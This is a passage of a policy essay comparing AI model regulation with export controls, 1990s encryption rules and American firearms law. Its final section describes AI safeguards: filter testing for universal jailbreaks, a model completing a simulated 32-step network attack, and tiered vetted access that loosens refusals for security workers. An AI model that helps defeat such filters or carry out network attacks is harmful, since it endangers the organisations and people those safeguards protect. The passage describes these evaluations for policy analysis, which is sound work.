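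The government's best reply is that access can leak technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review answers that the deemed-export rule exempts the version of ordinary software that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The government's reply is also too narrow, since distillation is a reason to limit bulk querying but has no bearing on someone who asks a few dozen questions a week.

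Rozenshtein considers another theory, under which a model's answer could itself be an export if it contained working attack code. American regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the controlled items include some hacking tools. This theory would fit the government's stated fear much better than a ban on access, and it would turn export law into a rule about what models may write for foreigners. But Lutnick imposed the requirement on the models by name, and he did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help anyone build.

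No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Officials still treat the power as available. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary process for showing it new models before release. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that export controls can keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

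### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 entries, 23 of them concerning AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. An earlier revision had shortened the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023).

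China's draft export controls would ban some exports outright. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, lists the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and those of AI agents that serve defence, key infrastructure or core government work. Most of the newly listed technologies would need a licence instead. Some transfers have needed advance registration since the day the ministries published the draft.

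The draft applies when a Chinese company deploys a restricted model overseas. It does not apply when foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is also exempt. A Chinese developer might need a licence to install a restricted model on a server in Toronto, but not to let a programmer there use it through a website.

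The ministries describe the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Most of it seems intended to keep valuable know-how at home. Distinguishing between transferring know-how and selling answers makes sense for that purpose, because selling answers brings in foreign customers and gives little of the know-how away. The distinction would not stop a foreign user from getting attack code out of a Chinese model.

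### Copies, remote access and speed

Export control works best on goods that are hard to make and easy to count. A country that buys ten machine tools can't easily copy them, and it will need spare parts and servicing, so the seller keeps some influence after delivery. A model's weights are a file. Once one copy leaves the developer's control, the recipient can make as many more as it likes and no inspector can find them all, so a licence for weights has to work the first time. American controls on AI mainly targeted chips and hardware until June 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*), partly because the chips that run the weights are physical goods.

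Officials examine an export closely beforehand because they have little control over the goods afterwards. A developer that sells access to a hosted model, by contrast, keeps control of the model. For customers at home or abroad, it can read requests, change the filter overnight and cut off a single customer. Governments therefore have less need to stop such a service at the border, and the part of export licensing worth borrowing is the check on the buyer and the purpose. The 26 June exemption for approved organisations came close to this, and so does vetted access.

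Using the border rule anyway conflicts with the Trump administration's programme to persuade other countries to build on American AI. Dean Ball, who once advised that administration on AI, told Axios that suddenly removing the best models from all foreign use showed the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant" to those in charge (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). A foreign hospital or bank that lost access to Fable in an evening has good reason to keep a Chinese or open-weight model in reserve, which weakens any later restriction.

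The remaining difference is that export control lists change more slowly than AI models. The Wassenaar countries took four years to correct one definition, and the United States took about four more to put the corrected version into force. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, a successor in September and another in November, so a list entry describing the most dangerous model of the summer would have been out of date by Christmas. The "is informed" letter is fast enough, since Commerce went from first warning to global shutdown in about a day, but it removes the published threshold that lets a company know in advance whether its product is legal to sell.

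## What do the disputes over encryption show?

For most of the 1990s the United States applied its export controls to encryption software, which people could copy as easily as an AI model's weights. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The same program serves banks, dissidents and drug dealers. Officials couldn't tell which users would do harm, so they limited the strength of the encryption that could be exported.

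### Short keys for foreigners

A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who has to try them all. American rules generally allowed companies to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Americans could use keys of 128 bits or more. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about 10 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

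The rules also covered RSA, a method that browsers and servers used to agree on a secret key. Woodfield (2015), in *FREAK Attack*, puts the limit for exported web encryption at 512 bits. RSA keys have to be longer because an attacker can break one by splitting a large number into its two prime factors, without trying every key.

Netscape therefore made two editions of its web browser. The weak edition was easier to download, so many Americans used it too. In 1995 a French student broke one of its 40-bit keys in eight days, using idle computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The government had been offering exporters 56 bits as a concession.

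Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon left the country. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters published the source code as printed books, which the export rules exempted, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the working program. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

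### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried offering strong encryption that the government could decrypt. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the Clipper chip for telephones. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves of the permanent key, decrypt the block and listen. The receiving chip wouldn't decrypt the call unless the block passed a check.

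In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the check was only 16 bits long. That allows 65,536 values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour. The user would then have had the government's strong encryption without giving the police a usable block.

The commercial problem was worse, because the chip was voluntary and few buyers wanted a phone to which the American government held a key when they could buy one without such a key. AT&T sold few Clipper phones, mostly to the government, and the scheme had failed within about three years. Criminals could avoid the chip by buying a different phone, so it would mainly have exposed the calls of people with nothing to hide.

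### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence under the rules for arms exporters, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges held that programmers use source code to express ideas. They found the licensing system an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the panel decided.

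Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In April 2000 another appeals court held in his lawsuit that the First Amendment protects source code. It also accepted that the government may have good reasons to regulate what code does, and sent the case back to the lower court. Neither lawsuit therefore produced a final ruling that the export limits were unconstitutional.

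By then the government had mostly given up. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post open source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuits probably helped, but so did software companies that were losing foreign sales and an online retail industry that needed secure payments.

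A developer of open-weight models might make Bernstein's argument today. The argument would be weaker, because the judges relied on the fact that programmers read source code to learn from it, and nobody can read billions of model weights that way. Whether a chatbot's answers are speech is a separate question.

### The bill arrives in 2015

A browser that opens a secure connection lists the encryption methods it supports, and the website's server chooses one. Because of the export limits, software makers had added deliberately weak "export-grade" methods to browsers and servers. Many kept them after 2000 so that old browsers could still connect, and then forgot about them.

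Researchers announced the FREAK flaw on 3 March 2015. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, who tracked its effects, credit the discovery to Karthikeyan Bhargavan of the French research institute INRIA and his team. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as the wifi in a café, could change the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The server would send a 512-bit RSA key, and a bug made many browsers accept it although they had asked for a strong one. The attacker could then factor the key and read or alter the traffic. Many servers created one weak key when they started up and kept reusing it, so factoring it once could work against every visitor until the next restart.

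More than a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable to the FREAK attack, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). A report on dotat.at puts the figure at over 36% of more than 14 million sites, or about five million, and says that an attack took some seven hours and could cost as little as $100. *Attack of the week* (2015), by the cryptographer Matthew Green on Cryptography Engineering, lists among the vulnerable sites those of the White House, the tax service, the FBI's tip line and the NSA, which had originally wanted the weak keys.

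The Logjam attack followed two months later. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes how it targeted Diffie-Hellman, another way to agree on a key, in which both sides do arithmetic with a shared prime number. Most of an attacker's work depends only on that prime, so after a week of computing on one 512-bit prime, the researchers could break an individual connection that used it in about a minute. About 8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable, and 82% of vulnerable servers used the same prime, so one week's preparation was enough to attack roughly 7% of all the secure sites in that group.

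Nobody has publicly traced a large theft to either flaw, so the known harm is years of exposure and a lot of repair work. But officials who weighed the export limits in the 1990s had no way to account for it. A programmer who set up a web server in 2014 could have exposed her customers because of a rule the government had abandoned when she was at school. A hosted model's output filter leaves no such flaw behind once the developer loosens it.

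### What the police do instead

American law settled on investigating suspects rather than restricting encryption products. Police can get a warrant for a phone, for messages that a company holds in readable form, or for records of who contacted whom. A 1994 statute requires telephone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps, but not to decrypt what customers encrypted with their own keys. Britain also punishes people who refuse a lawful demand to hand over a key.

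When these methods fail, police can break into the device, which is known as lawful hacking. After the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and in March 2016 the FBI dropped the case because a contractor had unlocked the phone. Police have since gone after whole networks. The FBI secretly ran an encrypted phone service called ANOM, and its users' messages led to more than 800 arrests in June 2021.

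Lawful hacking gives governments a reason to keep software flaws secret instead of having them repaired. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, spread through a flaw that the NSA had built a tool to exploit. Lawful hacking is also expensive, and a local police force with hundreds of locked phones can't run an operation like ANOM.

### The argument over exceptional access

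Many governments still want exceptional access, a way for companies to give investigators readable data when a judge approves. Their best argument is that a warrant should get police the data it covers. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British government spokesperson who points out that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and says the online world should be no different. When a company doesn't hold the key, a judge can approve the search and the police still can't read the data. The spokesperson also argues that elected governments and judges should decide this, not technology companies.

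Cryptographers answer that nobody knows how to build such access safely. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen specialists including Blaze, gives several reasons. Modern systems delete each key soon after use so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages, and exceptional access would require keeping some means of reading them. It would also make systems more complex, and therefore more likely to have flaws. Whoever held the keys would become a target for foreign intelligence services. A company that gave the US government access would also struggle to refuse the Chinese government.

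Intruders have exploited police access before. In 2004 and 2005 somebody used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen in on about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 American officials found that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied some information related to court-ordered surveillance.

In 2018 two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed that companies silently add the police to a conversation as an extra participant, leaving the cipher unchanged. This avoids a master key, but the app would have to deceive its users about who was listening, and anyone who gained control of that function could also listen secretly. The officials also argued, according to Martin, that criminals would not switch services if they knew about such access. This is a fair point, since many criminals are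 careless, though the most dangerous ones are probably the most careful.

More than thirty years after the Clipper chip, no government has published a design for access to encrypted data that outside experts generally accept as safe. I think this engineering problem is enough reason to reject a master key, though the evidence investigators lose to encryption still matters.

### Britain's order to Apple

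Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple can't read that data even if a court orders it to. Early in 2025 the British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that can require a company to change how its service works. The government said the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability" to help investigators.

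In February 2025 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection, an optional encryption feature for iCloud, in Britain. All British users lost the option because a few of them might be criminals. Apple says it has never built a back door and never will. It also says 15 categories of iCloud data remain end-to-end encrypted by default, which means that only the people communicating, or the user's own devices, hold the keys.

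Britain's first order over Apple's encryption covered users in every country and caused a dispute with the US government. In August 2025 the American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it, The Record reported. A second order in September covered only British users, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption*.

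Until November 2026 the UK government would neither confirm nor deny that it had given Apple an encryption order. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal then ruled that the order's existence no longer had to be kept secret. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that one of Apple's five grounds for challenging the order concerns whether the government can use the power behind it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The tribunal has not decided whether the order is lawful, and it will hear the main case in the first half of 2027.

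### Scanning messages in the European Union

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". It would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Because companies can't read encrypted messages, the usual proposal is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks a photo or message before encrypting it.

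For now scanning is voluntary and leaves out end-to-end encrypted messages. The temporary law that permitted it lapsed on 3 April 2026. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that a replacement, adopted in July, runs until 3 April 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan under these rules.

The case for scanning rests on how many investigations depend on it. The EPP Group, the largest party group in the European Parliament, says in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that four in five criminal investigations began with reports from platforms, and that the lapse led to the loss of as many as 55,000 reports a day. These are a campaigning party's figures, and reports are not the same as offences or even distinct images. Still, if the share is roughly right, ending all scanning would leave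 many children without help.

Negotiators have not agreed on the permanent law. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that they had provisionally excluded encrypted content from its scope. But a leaked draft from the Irish presidency of the Council drops the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, and the German bar association warns that this could permit client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The member states want to make voluntary scanning permanent, while Parliament instead wants compulsory orders aimed at suspects. Nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The next negotiating session is due on 8 December.

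The risk of false matches also depends on what the software looks for. It finds known abuse images by comparing a digital fingerprint of each picture with a list, which produces few false matches. Detecting new images, or adults grooming children, requires a classifier, which brings back the base-rate problem. Negotiators still disagree about whether voluntary scanning may extend to new images and grooming.

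### How far the comparison holds

Limiting a cipher's strength weakens it for every user, whether a bank or a drug dealer. A hosted AI model processes each request in readable form, so its developer can have it refuse some requests and answer others. The closest AI equivalent to limiting encryption to 40-bit keys is keeping a model from learning a subject, because that also weakens the product for everyone.

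The harms also fall on different people. Weak encryption exposes all its users to thieves, including those who don't know it is weak. An output filter mostly harms the people it wrongly blocks, who at least notice. But if a filter stops a programmer from testing whether her security repair worked, the customers whose data is on her server share the risk.

Encryption mostly helps criminals hide, and police can often find other evidence. An AI model may instead give someone an ability they lacked, and if they use it to start an epidemic, a later investigation can't undo the harm. The fact that the world has coped well with strong encryption is therefore weak evidence that it could cope with models that answer everything.

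The cryptographers' warning about keys does apply to logs. A developer that stores a month of every customer's prompts, as Anthropic initially required for Fable 5, creates the kind of concentrated target that *Keys Under Doormats* describes. Deleting the logs sooner leaves less for an attacker to steal, but the developer then detects less misuse.

All of these differences depend on the developer running the model. If someone uses an open-weight model on her own laptop to break into a server, the police are back to seizing the laptop, hacking it, or proving the break-in from the evidence she left behind.

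## What does firearms law show?

A gun maker has little control over a rifle it has sold, much as an AI developer has little control over a model someone has downloaded. American law deals with this through rules about the weapon, the person who has it and the crimes people commit with it. Researchers have studied these rules for decades, so there is better evidence on their effects than on those of any rule about AI.

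### The weapon, the person and the act

Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot per trigger pull. Owners have had to register machine guns since 1934, and civilians have not been able to buy newly made ones since 1986. The rule is fairly easy to apply because it depends on what the gun does, and few people have a lawful need for one.

Bans on semi-automatic rifles, which fire one shot per trigger pull, are harder to write. The 1994 federal ban named some models and defined others by features such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed the features and sold very similar rifles until the ban expired in 2004. Some states and counties also have bans. On 2 December 2026 the Supreme Court heard a challenge to the ban in Cook County, Illinois, and the Duke Center for Firearms Law expects a decision in June (*SCOTUS Gun Watch 12/7/2026*, 2026).

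Licensed manufacturers must also put a serial number on every gun. The number helps police trace a gun found at a crime scene to the dealer who first sold it, though it doesn't prevent anyone from buying or firing one. Logs and watermarks similarly help trace AI output to its source.

Other federal rules concern the buyer. People with felony convictions may not have guns, and licensed dealers must check each customer against an FBI system. Federal law does not require this check from private sellers who are not in the business of dealing in guns. Some states cover these private sales with permit-to-purchase laws, which require a buyer to first get a permit from the police or another authority.

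Criminal law covers what people do with guns. Robbery is a crime with any weapon, and federal law adds at least five years in prison for carrying a gun during a violent or drug-trafficking crime. State self-defence laws determine when shooting someone is lawful.

Britain is much stricter about who may own a gun and why. Someone who wants a rifle must give the police a good reason for owning it, such as target shooting or controlling deer, and self-defence doesn't count. Parliament also banned almost all private handguns after a man killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane in 1996. England and Wales now have around 30 gun homicides a year, while the United States, with about five and a half times as many people, had roughly 15,000 in 2024. The law can't explain the whole gap, because gun homicide was already rare in Britain before the handgun ban.

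### What the evidence supports

The research organisation RAND has spent a decade reviewing studies of American gun laws. In January, RAND (2026) published the last scheduled edition of its review, which covers 18 types of policy and 207 studies, up from 67 studies in the first edition. RAND rates the evidence for each effect as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. According to the website We Are The Mighty, a "supportive" rating means that several strong studies found effects in the same direction.

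| Target | Rule | What RAND found |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Bans on assault weapons | Inconclusive on mass shootings (2023 edition) |
| Weapon | Limits on magazine size | Limited evidence of fewer mass shootings (2023 edition) |
| Person | Background checks by dealers | Moderate evidence of fewer gun homicides (2023 edition) |
| Person | Permit-to-purchase laws | More confidence than before that they may reduce homicides (2026 edition) |
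| Person | Laws on keeping guns away from children | Supportive evidence of fewer deaths and injuries among children (2023 edition) |
| Act | "Stand your ground" laws, which remove the duty to retreat before using deadly force | Supportive evidence of more gun homicides (2023 and 2026 editions) |

The evidence is stronger for rules about who can have a gun than for bans on particular weapons. The evidence on rules about how people use guns is less direct, because it comes from states that relaxed them. The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence, reports that violence increased because of laws requiring officials to let most applicants carry a concealed gun. This suggests that people respond to laws on using guns, but it doesn't show how much longer prison sentences would deter them.

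A law with an inconclusive rating may still work. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) says such policies "might well be quite effective" and attributes the inconclusive ratings to shortcomings in the research. Mass shootings are rare, and researchers define them differently. Americans also own between 265 million and 393 million guns, so a ban on new sales changes the total slowly. Buyers can also cross state lines. California's government reports that 42% of the guns its police recovered and traced in 2025 came from dealers in other states.

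Suicides account for just over half of American gun deaths. RAND found that 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states is associated with the share of households that own guns. This is only a correlation, and Alaska and Colorado have much higher suicide rates than states with similar ownership. But it fits the idea that someone acting on impulse is less likely to look for a substitute for a gun.

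### The shield for gun makers

In the 1990s and early 2000s, cities and victims sued gun companies over crimes others committed with their products. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most such suits against makers and dealers. *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico's Gun Lawsuit* (2025), from the law firm Wiley, describes the act's first big test in the Supreme Court. Mexico had sued seven manufacturers and a distributor, arguing that they helped dealers who illegally supplied traffickers. In June 2025 the court ruled unanimously that Mexico's allegations did not amount to aiding and abetting illegal sales, because knowing that some dealers break the law and doing little about it is not enough.

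The act has exceptions, and Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the ruling left them in place. Victims can still sue over defective guns. A seller can be liable for supplying a gun to someone it knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. Victims can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if this caused the harm. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook school used this last exception to sue Remington over its advertising, and the company's insurers paid $73 million in 2022. Gun groups have since asked the Supreme Court to review a suit over advertisements by Daniel Defense, another rifle maker (Knighton, 2026, *NRA, SAF Urge SCOTUS to Take Up Daniel Defense Case*).

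Politicians have proposed narrower and broader liability shields for AI developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect a developer from liability for its model's mistakes when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses the model for a client. The developer would have to publish documentation about the model and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. The Trump administration's framework of March 2026 is closer to the gun law. It would have Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

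The RISE Act leaves a trained person responsible for checking the AI's answer, which is a reasonable basis for shielding the developer from liability. The administration's proposal is harder to justify, because an AI developer usually knows far more about its customers than a gun maker, which mostly sells to wholesalers and never deals with the person who fires the gun. OpenAI's staff, for example, had allegedly read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations. Even a shield modelled on the gun law might therefore allow a claim that a company kept serving someone it knew was dangerous, although OpenAI could respond that it closed the account it had flagged.

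Protection from lawsuits also matters more when there is little regulation. American gun makers are already largely protected from lawsuits over misuse, and they are largely free of safety regulation too, because the federal agency that oversees consumer product safety has no authority over guns. If Congress protected AI developers from lawsuits without requiring precautions in advance, it would create the same gap for AI.

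### Guns that people make at home

Rules for licensed makers and dealers don't cover people who make guns at home. Federal law generally lets anyone who may own a gun make one for personal use without a serial number. Police call these "ghost guns" because they are hard to trace. American police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023 (Lieb, 2026, *First-of-its-kind law in New York*).

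Many ghost guns started as kits of nearly finished parts. In 2022 the federal firearms agency extended its definition of a firearm to kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun. Commercial sellers then had to get licences, put serial numbers on the kits and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The rule works because people who want kits have to get them from sellers, but it doesn't stop someone from 3D-printing a gun at home.

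California tightened its law on gun parts in 2022. California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026) reports that police there recovered three ghost guns in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021. The number fell 37% from 2021 to 2025, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). The new rules may have contributed to the drop, but recoveries peaked in late 2021 and early 2022, before the rules took effect. Everytown, a gun control group that sponsored California's printer bill, counted a 1,000% rise in recoveries of 3D-printed guns between 2020 and 2024. Some people may have switched from gun kits to 3D printing.

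3D-printed guns are made from computer files, so New Jersey tried to stop people from sharing the files. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, had published files for a single-shot plastic pistol, the Liberator, in 2013. Federal officials first used arms export rules against the company, as they had against Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, and settled with it in 2018. That July New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue. The company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. In November the state made it a crime to give such files to anyone in New Jersey without a manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed put the files back online in 2020, but it now screens out unlicensed New Jersey residents.

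The company also sued, arguing that its files are speech. In February 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the claim. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Defense Distributed had not described its files in enough detail for the court to decide whether the First Amendment covered them, and it had declined an earlier chance to add to its complaint. In August the company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In September the justices told New Jersey to respond, according to Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*. They have not yet said whether they will take the case.

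The appeals court's test would probably further weaken the claim that publishing model weights is speech. New Jersey's success has limited practical effect, though, because copies of the Liberator files have been circulating for 13 years.

### Printers that refuse

In 2026 New York and California tried to require 3D printers to block gun designs. New York's law, which the governor signed in May, will require printers to check each design with a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" and reject gun parts. It also covers machines that cut parts from solid material. A working group of experts has a year to recommend standards, and the state can build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, to help companies develop the software. The requirement starts in 2029 at the earliest, and the law suspends it for as long as the experts find it technologically infeasible (Public.Law's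 *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*).

California's AB 2047, which aims to make 3D printers block the printing of guns, became law on 26 September in a much weaker form than its sponsors wanted. The June version set a deadline of December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns. The final version depends on ASTM International, which writes technical standards (CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026). If ASTM publishes a standard for blocking technology, the state has 24 months to issue rules based on it. If ASTM hasn't published one by July 2029, the state can stop checking for it. Printers that people already own are exempt (Morales, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, 2026). Washington State's legislature also considered a blocking requirement, with up to five years in prison for selling a printer without the technology.

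Printing specialists doubt that the software can work. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports both states' legislation but that "it's not going to work". Someone can get around the software by altering a design, splitting it into pieces, or finishing the printed part by hand. The software could also block harmless objects. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation gives the example of an S-shaped wall hanger that resembles a part for converting a gun to automatic fire. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) mentions a hand drill, which looks somewhat like a pistol.

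A coalition of technology and civil rights groups also objects on privacy grounds. Home printers have little computing power, so the coalition expects manufacturers to check designs on their own servers, where they could see everything their customers print. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, security engineer Schneier compares the idea to copy protection, another attempt to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing.

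Supporters of the requirement have some evidence. An employee of Physna, which makes shape-comparison software, told Lieb that the technology is mature, though Physna would profit from the requirement. Matching a design against a library is also easier than recognising a new one, just as matching known abuse images is easier than classifying new ones. Matching would probably stop a beginner who downloads a well-known file and tries to print it. But police in San Jose arrested a teenager who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns, and someone that committed would have had good reason to learn to get round the software.

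Stevenson is certain that ASTM will never publish a standard, because he thinks reliable detection is impossible. He may be too confident, since the Senate committee's staff had heard that ASTM planned to publish one in 2028. But the staff found no existing performance standards for gun-detection software, and they expected it to miss some guns and block some harmless prints. Nobody has published a measured error rate for gun detection on ordinary print jobs, so legislators passed these laws without the figures needed to judge whether blocking is worthwhile.

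### Where the analogy fails

A gun is made to apply force, but most of what AI models write has nothing to do with force. The public loses little from a ban on machine guns, whereas a ban on discussing software flaws would stop a great deal of useful work. The machine gun ban is therefore a good precedent only for restricting outputs that are narrow, easy to define and rarely needed for lawful work.

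A gun also can't judge its user. Some "smart" guns recognise their owner's fingerprint, but they fire whether the owner is practising at a range or robbing a bank. An AI model receives requests in words, and it can help with a repair while declining to write an attack. Its judgement is often wrong, but the only comparison in gun law is the printer software, which can assess only an object's shape.

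Firearms rules about people transfer to AI better than rules about the guns themselves. A background check covers the buyer's past once, at the sale, and the dealer usually never learns what happened to the gun. A company that hosts a model can check who a customer is and then watch for misuse for as long as the account is open, so vetting customers could in principle work better than a background check. But a rejected customer can turn to a provider that doesn't vet, just as a rejected gun buyer can turn to a seller who doesn't run checks.

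Open-weight models are more like 3D printers, because their makers lose control of them once they are in someone's home. California exempted the printers already in people's homes because it had no practical way to change them.

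## How should help with biology and hacking be controlled?

AI developers restrict their models most tightly in biology and computer security, because misuse there could hurt far more people than a home-made gun could. In both fields, defenders and attackers need much of the same help.

In gene therapy, doctors use small viruses that cause no known disease to carry working genes into a patient's cells. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The model did better than software designed for work on proteins, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Anthropic warns that the same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

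The worst outcomes in biology are permanent, since a virus that spreads between people can't be recalled. A hacked company can usually restore its data and fix the security flaw, but it can't take back stolen medical records, and patients can die when a hospital's computers go down.

Biology differs from hacking in what has to happen after the model answers, because making a virus takes materials, equipment and practical skill. In 2025 researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that stood in for this work. Of those with AI models, 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet (Hong et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The gap could easily be due to chance, and the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but those were much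 weaker than Mythos 5.

If a model helps someone with biology, suppliers of materials can still stop them. Hacking has no laboratory stage, so once a model has helped, the main remaining defence is to have already fixed the flaw. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

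### Two versions of one model

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. Anthropic later added roughly 150 more. It chose water and power companies, healthcare providers and others whose software many people depend on. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes Anthropic's estimate that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

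In June 2026 those partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, and everybody else got Fable 5, the same model behind filters. Before launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters on almost any request, and found none. The UK institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that they can be caught before anyone uses them widely.

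Security workers whom the filters obstruct can now apply for fewer restrictions, including access to Mythos 5.2, the current version. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Two days |
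| Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Two weeks, longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and flight controls | None |

An individual shows a passport or similar document, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. An organisation gives its registration details and confirms that it protects its accounts. A penetration-testing firm, which customers pay to attack their own systems, needs further evidence for Red Team Access. It can show a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers, supply a recent report, contract or client reference, and confirm that it runs background checks.

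These checks establish a person's identity and occupation. They can't show what a qualified tester will do later, so Anthropic keeps some limits for everyone. No tier allows extortion, mass destruction of data, or any request whose malicious purpose the user has stated. Vetted security workers get fewer refusals, but they must let Anthropic store their data for monitoring, though some organisations that already had an exemption keep it.

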